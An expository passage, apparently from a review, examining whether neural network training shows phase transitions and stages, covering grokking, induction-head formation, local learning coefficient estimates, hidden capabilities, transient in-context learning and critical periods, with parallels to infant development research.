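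Ecologists have more experience with false alarms. Kéfi and colleagues' grazing model showed that slowing down can precede smooth changes. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested warning signals on ten honeybee colonies, five of which collapsed. In the paper's models, collapse involved a bifurcation with critical slowing down. But even in simulations with simple, uncorrelated noise, the signals took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, so a year of data was not enough.

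In the real hives, the researchers scored each signal by how often it ranked a colony that collapsed above one that survived. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. With daily data, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation, the similarity of successive measurements, scored 0.48. Average temperature scored slightly better, at 0.57. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores, but the signals also often rose in healthy colonies.

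Proverbio and colleagues distinguish three questions that also apply to grokking: whether the system can undergo a suitable transition, whether the available data can reveal the signal, and whether the signal helps to predict the outcome. All ten of Truong and colleagues' main runs grokked, so they cannot show how often the entropy signal gives a false alarm. Their comparison with other predictors also left out elapsed training time, which could predict grokking well if most runs take about equally long to grok.

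Verma's study comes closest to a proper test of prediction. Verma used measurements from epoch 1,000 to predict whether a network would still generalise much later, and set a pass mark of 0.85 on the same kind of score before looking at the results. The method was fitted to 998 runs and then tested on 50 new ones with different strengths of weight decay, where it scored 0.799 and failed. The most informative single input was the strength of weight decay, which the experimenter already knew.

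Such long-term predictions matter because some networks lose the ability to generalise after gaining it. Of 20 networks that Verma trained for 20,000 epochs, 16 still generalised at the end. In one of the longest-studied runs, test accuracy fell to 46%. The generalising solution is therefore not always a permanent attractor, even when the data and settings stay the same.

### Many order parameters

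These experiments use several different quantities as order parameters, and they also vary different things.

| Quantity | What it describes | What changes when it is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the Fourier circuit | How far the general solution has formed | Time within a run |
| Spectral contrast m | How much activity the top five directions hold | Training fraction, at several values of p |
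| Number of features learned | How many patterns a linear network uses | Strength of the weight penalty |
| Spectral entropy H | How evenly activity is spread | Time within a run |
| Avalanche dimension D | How gradient cascades grow with network size | Time relative to grokking |
| Similarity of attention heads | How alike the heads' attention patterns are | Time and weight decay |

Verma's survey lists more, including topological measures of shape and measures of the spectrum of the weights. Researchers who call grokking a phase transition may therefore mean a change over time in one network, or a boundary between training fractions or between strengths of weight decay. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

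The variety isn't surprising, because when a network replaces memorised answers with a compact circuit, almost any summary of its activity, weights or gradients is likely to change at around the same time. Some of the measures also overlap. Truong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 between spectral entropy and the alignment of the network's activity with Fourier waves, so entropy may mostly be another way to detect the circuit. In their MLP, entropy fell but the Fourier waves did not appear, which makes the circuit the better indicator of generalisation on this task.

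Kelso and colleagues had less choice about what to measure in the finger experiments, because the relative phase directly distinguished the two movement patterns and a model predicted how it should fluctuate. Researchers have rarely compared the measures proposed for grokking on the same runs. Verma did compare one, the variation between attention heads, with a version of the local learning coefficient and found a correlation of 0.46. That estimate came from only 11 checkpoints, and the plausible range was −0.20 to 0.82.

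## Measurements of language models during training

Networks that grok make many training passes over a small, closed set of problems, while a language model trains mostly on new text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, no one has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to language models. Researchers have therefore looked for stages directly in language models by measuring the models' behaviour and internal structure at successive checkpoints.

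### How induction heads form

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions Ada Okafor and later returns to "Ada". A model with induction heads tends to predict "Okafor", even if it never met the name in training. This takes two steps:

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer looks one word back. At "Okafor", it records that the word before was "Ada".
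2. At the second "Ada", the induction head in a later layer searches for a position with that record. It finds "Okafor" and raises the probability of that word.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form abruptly. To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, they took its loss at the 500th token of a passage and subtracted its loss at the 50th. A token is a word or word fragment. If the loss is 2.6 at the 500th token and 3.0 at the 50th, the score is −0.4, and a lower score means the model makes better use of the passage. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the score improved sharply between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump.

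Olsson and colleagues also changed the network's design so that the attention calculation already included what a previous-token head normally contributes. One-layer networks then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper networks made the transition sooner. This resembles Thelen's treadmill experiment. Calling the previous-token step a rate-limiting component is explanatory here because the experimenters could identify the missing part and supply it.

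*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a simplified transformer whose training the researchers could describe with 19 quantities. Three of them grew large, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers removed other quantities, the head formed just as well and slightly faster. In this small system, the drop in loss comes from the induction head.

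It is less clear that each head forms suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads developed gradually and their contributions added up to a sharp overall change.

The timing of the change is fairly regular. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple equation that uses the number of passages in each training step and the length of each passage to predict when induction heads form. Model size doesn't affect the timing. Experimenters can set the number and length of passages, but the equation predicts only when the change happens, not which attractors exist. The paper uses "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably, but consistent timing across model sizes doesn't show that the change is a phase transition in the stricter sense.

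### Stages in two small transformers

Unlike Olsson and colleagues, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find stages without knowing in advance which ability to look for. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* describes how they used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how many directions in parameter space the data constrain. They trained two transformers: a language model with two layers of attention and about 3 million parameters, and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned a regression task. Each sequence in the regression task contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to work out the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next output.

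No one can calculate the LLC of such a network exactly. The researchers estimated it at each checkpoint w* by drawing many nearby parameter settings w, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours settings with a low loss L. The second pulls the draws back towards the checkpoint, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The number of examples is n, and β works like an inverse temperature. The estimate is

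λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*)).

For example, if nβ = 100 and the average loss is 0.2 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, the draws spread out until that direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. That direction therefore adds ½ to the estimate, which matches the definition of the LLC.

Hoogland and colleagues then smoothed the curve of estimates against the logarithm of training time and looked for plateaus, where its slope was close to zero. They treated each plateau as a boundary between two stages.

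| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts each token from the one before |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position and learns common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |
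| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts the average output, ignoring earlier pairs |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse on such inputs, and many weights shrink to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

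(LM stands for the language model and LR for linear regression.)

In this study, a "stage" is a period of change, and the boundaries between stages are the stable moments. This is nearly the opposite of Piaget's usage, in which stages are stable ways of reasoning with brief changes between them. A list of the study's stages doesn't show that anything changed abruptly. LM2, for example, ends seven times as far into training as it began.

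The boundaries are still meaningful. Hoogland and colleagues drew them from the LLC alone, and eight of the ten stages coincided with changes they could identify by other measures. Other training runs gave similar divisions. In the regression network, standard measures of curvature did not reveal clear boundaries. The researchers don't claim to have found every important change, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

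The researchers also found that during LM2, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same internal directions, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit. To recognise this, however, they had to know which heads would end up in the circuit.

### When the LLC falls

The estimated LLC fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4, so the networks became simpler by this measure. In the regression network, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many of the other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall. They do not know what caused the fall in LM3.

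These stages are hard to explain with saddle-to-saddle learning or singular learning theory, because the standard transitions in both lead to more complex solutions, while these stages led to simpler ones. Both L and λ fell in these three stages, so the later solution has lower free energy at every n by the formula nL + λ log n. An ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the start, unless the smaller terms that the formula leaves out matter a lot. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

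The formula also poorly predicts the timing of LM4, where the LLC rose. If we treat the start and end of that stage as competing solutions and assume the estimates are accurate, the later solution becomes preferable once 0.40n exceeds 8.62 log n, near n = 100. But the stage began after 8,500 training steps, when the network had already seen far more than 100 examples. A shortage of data cannot explain the delay, so the network probably needed the time to find the solution. The calculation is rough because the absolute values of the estimates may be wrong.

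### Single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in the same kind of language model. For each estimate, they varied one head's parameters and held all the others fixed.

The curves for different heads were similar early in training and then diverged. An automatic clustering method, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. In the second layer, heads with high values had memorised many common phrases, while heads with low values followed simple procedures, such as continuing a repeated pattern or closing a bracket.

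Wang and colleagues also measured the LLC on particular kinds of data. The model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code, so the researchers inferred that it specialised in patterns typical of code. They tested this by disabling each head in turn. As expected, disabling the head with the higher LLC on code mainly affected predictions that involved punctuation and special characters. Another head, in the first layer, appeared to change function during training. It handled one set of phrases at step 8,500 but helped to match brackets by the end.

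This gradual specialisation resembles what developmental scientists call differentiation, in which similar parts take on distinct roles. The resemblance does not require an attractor or a bifurcation. The researchers assigned head types at the end of training, so an observer at step 2,000 could not use them to predict what each head would become.

### A transition in word formation

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden change in a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to imitate Shakespeare, generating text one character at a time. They generated text at successive checkpoints and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. The variety of incorrect words peaked around epoch 250 out of 600 and then collapsed. In the same period, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 letters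 to about 2.5. The average over five training runs showed this pattern, although the loss curves stayed smooth.

Their main order parameter is the index of dispersion,

D = variance / mean,

for the number of correct words in each stretch of 21 words. Rare, independent events have a D close to 1, and a lower value means that the events are more evenly spread. During training, D for correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while D for incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this exchange as a sign that the model's language had reorganised.

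The same exchange occurs if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word stretch then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the mean gives a D of 1 − p for correct words, and the same calculation gives p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, however smoothly, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The exchange therefore shows only that the model got more words right.

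The peak in incorrect words may mean that the model had begun to produce longer words before it could spell them, much as infants' reaching got worse for a time before it improved. But Hong and Hong trained only one size of model and didn't vary a control parameter, so they could not tell a phase transition from a crossover. Common words also appeared gradually. The model's most frequent outputs were mostly fragments at epoch 150, but included "to" and "my" by epoch 250 and "you" and "the" by epoch 350.

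### Larger models

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a regular order of learning in a wider range of models. The researchers tried to predict the probability a model gave each word from simple properties of the text, including the frequency of the word and of the five-word sequence it completed. The influence of word frequency rose steeply at first. When that influence peaked, the simple properties together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. After that, word frequency mattered less and the frequency of five-word sequences mattered more.

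The small language model similarly learned word pairs before longer phrases. The shared order may come from the text, since single words provide stronger and simpler statistics than long sequences. Deep linear networks also learn the strongest patterns first, and do so without a bifurcation.

Much of the work on larger models uses Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The researchers call this a phase transition. On a linear scale, the rise looks like a jump because it takes up only the first 1.4% of the 286-billion-token run. On a logarithmic scale, it looks more gradual because it spans a 31-fold increase in training tokens. Only four released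 checkpoints fall between the start and end of the rise, too few to show how abrupt it was.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study by van der Wal and colleagues which found that language models trained from different random seeds usually gain abilities at similar points in training, though some runs differed substantially. The timing in one run is therefore a reasonable guide to the timing in others, but it can be wrong.

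*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a higher LLC tolerated less compression. For quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

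Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect estimates made by sampling random settings around a model's parameters to agree with measurements made by rounding those parameters, because a solution that occupies a large volume of parameter space takes fewer bits to describe. Their agreement shows that the estimates measure a real property of large models. But both methods change the weights and measure how the loss responds, so they could agree because they both detect how robust a model is, even if the estimate isn't the exponent that the theory defines.

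### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examines whether this kind of geometry changes when the parts of a mechanism become important. Ji, Wang and Sun needed a skill whose mechanism they could identify independently, so they chose bracket matching. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")".

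Pythia-1B learned to predict the correct closing bracket gradually and only in part. At the end of training, its most probable next token was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. Because the skill grew gradually, the study can show whether geometry follows the growth of a mechanism, but not whether geometry marks a sudden transition.

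Ji and colleagues identified 26 components that take part in the task, then confirmed what these components do by removing particular information from them. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8% when they removed the record of which brackets were still open, but hardly changed when they removed random portions of the same size.

They next measured all 144 components of the model, 128 attention heads and 16 other blocks, at all 154 checkpoints. For each component they recorded two things:

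- **Causal effect:** how much the model's predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero.
- **Fisher trace:** how steeply the predictions changed when they shifted the component's parameters slightly. This is a measure of curvature related to the LLC, not the LLC itself.

They compared the changes in these quantities from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of the components had a positive correlation.

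Much of this correlation reflects a model-wide trend. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the typical causal change across the model instead of the component's own, the correlation was 0.50. The correlation was also almost as high for components outside the bracket circuit (0.49) as for those inside it (0.56). The Fisher trace therefore indicates fairly well when the model was changing, but it is a poor guide to which part was taking on a role.

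The eight attention heads in the first layer can compensate for one another, so removing all eight together did far more damage than the separate removals would suggest. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Van Geert's distinction between complicated and complex systems describes this coupling, which measurements of isolated parts miss.

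### How far the estimates move the weights

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the immediate surroundings of a solution, so an estimate should use only parameter settings that leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling method does not meet this requirement in Pythia-1B.

The method takes small steps that combine a pull towards lower loss, a pull towards the checkpoint and random noise. With 160 steps of size 10⁻⁵, the noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, which is larger than most weights in the model. Under standard settings, the typical weight ended up about three times its usual size away from its starting value. Ji and colleagues ran 48 such chains of steps, and none stayed in the region where the model kept its predictions.

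Most of the resulting estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The sampler had in effect trained the model a little further on the bracket strings and reached a lower loss than the checkpoint's. With a weaker pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler broke the model, and the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that a model would get by giving every token the same probability.

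A stronger pull does not solve the problem. To keep the weights close enough, γ would have to be about 700,000 instead of the standard 100. The pull would then outweigh the influence of the data, and the estimate would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of γ.

Ji and colleagues instead drew small random disturbances and used only those that preserved the model's predictions. In that region the loss is almost a perfect bowl, so curvature alone determines the estimate to within a small fraction of a percent. Each direction contributes

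½ × x / (1 + x),

where x is its curvature multiplied by a factor that the researchers choose. Steep directions contribute nearly ½ and flat ones nearly 0, but Pythia-1B has directions of every steepness in between. Raising the factor from 10⁴ to 10⁶ therefore increases the estimate about 16-fold. Within the range that they could measure, no single number stood out as the LLC.

This weakens the case for the LLC over older measures of curvature, at least in this model. However, the wide-ranging estimates tracked the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket was, with a correlation of 0.46 after the same adjustments, and none of the local measures did. From one checkpoint to the next, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates tracked the long trend but not the timing of particular changes, which is needed to draw stage boundaries.

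Ji and colleagues studied one model and mainly one artificial task. When they used brackets from natural text at the final checkpoint, the correlation between the LLC estimates and causal effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16. They did not test the small transformers in which Hoogland and colleagues found stages. Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but a stable estimate can still come from settings too far from the checkpoint.

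### Timing, cause and prediction

Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC and the network changed at the same time. The geometry might have shaped the network's development, or the network might have reorganised for another reason and altered the geometry. A third factor, such as growth in the weights, could also have changed both. Thelen's observations of infants' reaching left the cause uncertain in the same way. Olsson and colleagues' experiment with redesigned networks provides better evidence of cause, because the researchers supplied the part they thought was missing.

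Researchers have also mostly found stage boundaries after training. They can recognise a plateau only after seeing the part of the curve that follows it, and they then look for changes that coincide with it. With many possible measures, some change is likely to fall near any boundary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective and that no one has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

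Proponents accept many of these limits. Hoogland and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for work on causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they usually estimate the LLC where the theory does not strictly apply, because a network in mid-training is unlikely to be at a minimum. They also acknowledge that no one knows the true values for transformers. They argue that the order of the estimates is probably right even if the values are wrong, and that comparing heads or checkpoints requires only the order. Urdshals and colleagues add that compression gives an independent check at large scale.

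Their most persuasive argument is that the LLC can reveal a change that no one yet understands, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to work out the finished circuit for modular addition before they could measure its growth. The induction head that turned out to specialise in code supports this, because the estimate pointed to a difference that the researchers then confirmed by other means. But the researchers made that prediction about a network that had already finished training. The order of the estimates is also harder to rely on, because Ji and colleagues found that it changed with the kind of text and with the scale on which they measured the weights.

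A fair test of the local learning coefficient (LLC) would be to estimate it during training and use it to forecast the next transition. For induction heads, this forecast would have to be more accurate than the equation that uses only batch size and passage length, both of which researchers know before training begins.

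## Experiments that change the data, the prompt or the order of training

Measurements at successive checkpoints rarely show what causes a network to change. Thelen's group learned most about infants by changing the conditions they moved in, such as the load on their legs or the surface under their feet. Researchers can run similar experiments on networks with better controls, because they can train copies that differ only in their data or in when they receive it.

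### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Infants can step on a treadmill months before they walk. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar gap in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They trained it on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then prompted it for small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data, and used a separate classifier to evaluate the results.

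At first the network produced one of the familiar combinations, usually with the more noticeable feature correct. The stronger the contrast between red and blue in the training images, the sooner the network learned to vary colour, much as deep linear networks learn strong patterns first. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs produced small blue circles on request, while others still failed.

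Park and colleagues then tried two other ways of getting the network to produce small blue circles. First, they strengthened the component of the network's internal activity that represents blue. Second, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in amounts of red, green and blue. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps onwards. Neither worked earlier, so the interventions alone could not have produced the circles.

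A third experiment tested the module that converts prompts into internal signals. In runs that eventually responded to ordinary prompts, the researchers took this module from the end of training and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. Those checkpoints could then produce small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other methods. The rest of the network was therefore ready by that point, and the module was the rate-limiting component.

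The gap was much larger in a network trained on photographs of faces that included no women wearing hats. After 2 million steps, ordinary prompts still did not produce a picture of a woman in a hat. Internal interventions did, with accuracy rising at about 500,000 steps. Hiding the colour word in half of the prompts for red triangles also widened the gap. Three of five runs then failed to produce blue triangles from ordinary prompts even after 2,000 steps, whereas exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000.

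The logic is the same as in the treadmill experiment, except that a stronger signal for blue contains part of the answer, whereas a treadmill gives infants no instructions for alternating their legs.

Thelen and Smith would also object to the word "hidden". Park and colleagues distinguish a system's competence, the abilities it has, from its performance in a particular situation. Thelen and Smith reject that distinction, so they would not say that an infant who steps only on a treadmill already has the complete skill. The diffusion results are consistent with both views. The dynamic systems approach suggests this kind of experiment, but it did not predict which part would be missing or when the other parts would be ready.

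Park and colleagues hypothesise that the network gains these abilities in a phase transition, because different interventions start to work at the same time in every run. They did not test whether the change becomes sharper in larger systems. Their simple model of the learning path does not explain the sudden turn either. It assumes that the target of learning moves from a familiar combination to the correct one in proportion to

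1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t̂))),

where t̂ is the time at which the network learns the concept. The model needs this time as an input, so it can reproduce a turn but cannot say why one happens.

### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, to forecast abilities that a model does not yet show. They studied emergence across models of increasing size, but they also used checkpoints from within training runs. They found that models of different sizes performed similarly once they had reached the same loss.

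They described a model's score on a task with a line that stays flat until the loss L falls to some value E, and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Fine-tuning moves this bend to a higher loss, so a weaker model can do the task. More fine-tuning examples move it further. For D examples, the researchers fitted

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C.

To forecast performance without fine-tuning, they extrapolated down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. Suppose the bend is at a loss of 2.1 with 10,000 examples and 2.0 with 1,000. If α is 1, the bend drops by 0.1 each time the number of examples falls tenfold, so it should be at 1.8 with ten examples.

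Snell and colleagues fitted this formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, whose scores without fine-tuning were at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true bend. They then withheld the more advanced checkpoints to see how early they could forecast the bend. On a test of exam questions, they could do so with models that had used 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to pass the bend. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics problems and about 2 for the other two tasks.

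This is more than anyone has achieved with the local learning coefficient. But the formula includes a bend by design, so its success does not show that anything inside the model changes abruptly at that point. Fine-tuning also teaches the task, so an improvement could come from an existing ability or from new learning. In this respect, fine-tuning resembles months of treadmill training more than a single treadmill session. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether it brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change inside the model.

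### In-context learning that appears and then fades

In Thelen and Smith's theory, processes on different timescales shape one another. In the A-not-B task, for example, an infant's earlier reaches bias the next one. A language model also adapts on two timescales. Training changes its weights, and the model can pick up a new pattern from a single prompt without changing them, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

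In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data that the networks could predict either from the prompt or from knowledge stored in their weights. In-context learning, which uses the prompt, appeared first but often disappeared as the networks came to rely on their weights instead. Researchers had generally assumed that a network would keep this ability once it had gained it. The training loss kept falling throughout, so someone tracking only the loss would not have noticed the change.

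*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined the cause in transformers with two attention layers. The networks learned to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence showed two labelled characters, then a third from the same class as one of them. Because every class kept its label throughout training, a network could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it.

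To find out which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. If a character's usual label is 24 and the prompt pairs it with 25, a network that relies on the prompt answers 25 and one that relies on memory answers 24. In-context learning dominated early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then memory dominated. The late strategy still depended partly on the prompt. When the correct label appeared anywhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong character, the network chose it 98.7% of the time. When the label was missing, the network did little better than chance.

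The two strategies compete for the first layer and share the second. During in-context learning, previous-token heads in the first layer work with induction heads in the second. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the current position instead, while the second-layer heads continue to copy labels. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by exchanging layers between checkpoints. Earlier checkpoints behaved much as before when given the second layer from the end of training. When the researchers froze the first layer, the balance between the strategies stopped changing.

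The late strategy even helps the early one, in-context learning, to form. When the researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could succeed, training stalled on a long plateau. The network learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. That layer might have kept something from its own period of in-context learning, so they repeated the test with the second layer of a network whose data had never allowed in-context learning. This layer helped if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, but not earlier or later.

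Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is

L = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α × C,

where L₁ and L₂ measure how far the in-context strategy and the memory strategy are from completion, and C penalises the network for using the first layer for both. Suppose μ is 0.1 and the in-context strategy is complete, so L₁ is 0. The first part of the loss is then 0.1 × L₂, and the network can still improve by completing the memory strategy. If μ is 0, that part is already zero, so the faster in-context strategy can stay.

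The modellers chose μ and the speed of each strategy, so the fading is partly built into the model. But the model led them to look for two effects in real transformers. In the model, the memory strategy briefly gets worse when the in-context strategy is almost fully learned, and they found the same dip in a transformer's loss. They also inferred from the model that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as memory, so they made the labelled character in the prompt identical to the one in the question, and in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, although in-context learning fades so slowly at that size that the comparison run still had some of it.

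This result fits van Geert's branch of dynamic systems theory well, because his growth models also contain abilities that support and compete with one another. But his equations did not predict it, since they do not specify which abilities share parts. Singh and colleagues got their predictions from a model of these particular strategies.

Singh and colleagues call the effect of the late strategy on the early one "backwards hysteresis", but they did not test for hysteresis in the usual sense. In one experiment, they trained networks on data on which only the memory strategy worked and then moved them to the ordinary data. Only the networks that were moved early went through a period of in-context learning, but every network ended with the memory strategy regardless of when it was moved. Researchers could look for hysteresis by gradually raising and then lowering the share of prompts in which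 the characters are identical. If the network kept whichever strategy it already had over some range of shares, it would have two stable states in that range.

The parallel with infants is also limited because an infant's memory of a reach outlasts the trial, while a language model with frozen weights carries nothing from one prompt to the next unless someone stores it. The two timescales, processing a prompt and changing the weights, interact fully only during training, when the model's success at using the prompt changes the errors used to update its weights.

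### Reorganisation within a single prompt

A long prompt can also change how a trained model represents familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid, then listed the words along a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. They gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Without seeing the grid, the model had to continue the list with a grid neighbour of the last word.

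With enough context, the model's internal activity for the words came to resemble the layout of the grid. The researchers measured this with the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the model's average activity for word i and the sum covers all neighbouring pairs. Suppose "car" is next to "bird" and "bird" is next to "water". If the model represents the three words at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If it swaps "bird" and "water", the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. Lower energy therefore means that neighbours on the grid are closer together in the model.

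The energy fell as the prompt grew, and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Simple copying cannot explain this pattern. If a model answered correctly whenever the current word had already appeared, its expected accuracy after l words chosen at random from n would be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

With 50 words, this reaches 50% after about 34 words and 99% after about 228. If the model were copying, it would therefore improve fastest at the start, but it improved slowly at first and then quickly.

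Park and colleagues call the reorganisation "sudden" in their summary, but the caption to their main graph describes the representation as developing "continuously". Both descriptions can be true if a gradual internal change produces a rapid rise in accuracy, as in grokking. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even when models form representations like that of the grid, they often cannot apply them flexibly. It also reports that for some models and layouts the structure forms early and then degrades.

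What a model learned in training can also persist when the prompt contradicts it. When Park and colleagues used a prompt that put the days of the week in a new circular order, the usual order still dominated the model's internal activity, and the new one appeared in weaker patterns. But with enough context, the model followed the new order in its answers.

The competition between past experience and recent evidence resembles the A-not-B task. Prompt length is a better candidate for a control parameter here than the number of training steps, because researchers can set it while the weights stay fixed. However, the field model of infant reaching did not predict how much context Llama would need. A closer test would change the grid partway through a prompt and measure how long Llama kept following the old one. If Llama took longer to switch after seeing more of the first grid, as infants make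 more errors after more reaches to A, that would be evidence that the similarity goes beyond shared vocabulary.

### Critical periods and the timing of experience

A critical period is a stage of development when an experience has an effect that it cannot have later. In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported something similar in image classifiers. They trained networks first on blurred images, to imitate cataracts, and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks remained less accurate even after much more training on sharp images.

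Researchers later studied more specifically which examples matter at which time in language model training. Lee and colleagues measured how giving one word or word fragment extra weight in training would affect a model's predictions of others. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, extra weight on opening brackets improved predictions of closing brackets very early in training, and vice versa, but it soon began to interfere with them as the model learned to tell the two apart.

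They also trained a model of this size and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They tested it on random sequences that repeated halfway through, which a model can predict only by using the earlier half. The influence between the repeated parts rose sharply as induction heads formed, while the influence between unrepeated parts stayed low. But the heads' scores began to rise shortly before the influence did, so the rise in influence could not be used to predict that the heads were about to form.

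To test whether timing matters, Lee and colleagues trained transformers with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. For 500 steps in each run, they gave four times the usual weight to tokens that repeated an earlier pattern. The runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so they differed only in the timing of the extra weight. Without extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

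Extra weight in the first 500 steps, or between steps 1,000 and 1,500, delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it barely changed when they formed. Later it helped them form, most clearly in the windows that began at steps 4,000 and 5,000, and heads appeared as early as step 5,000. The researchers had predicted from the changing influence that the extra weight would help or hinder depending on when it was applied.

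This experiment shows when the network became receptive, but not whether it later stopped being receptive, because the last window ended before induction heads normally form. Experiments by Singh and colleagues come closer to showing both ends of a critical period, since second-layer weights supported in-context learning only if they came from the middle of training. Lee and colleagues also started every run from the same random point, so we do not know how much the effect of each window would vary across starting points.

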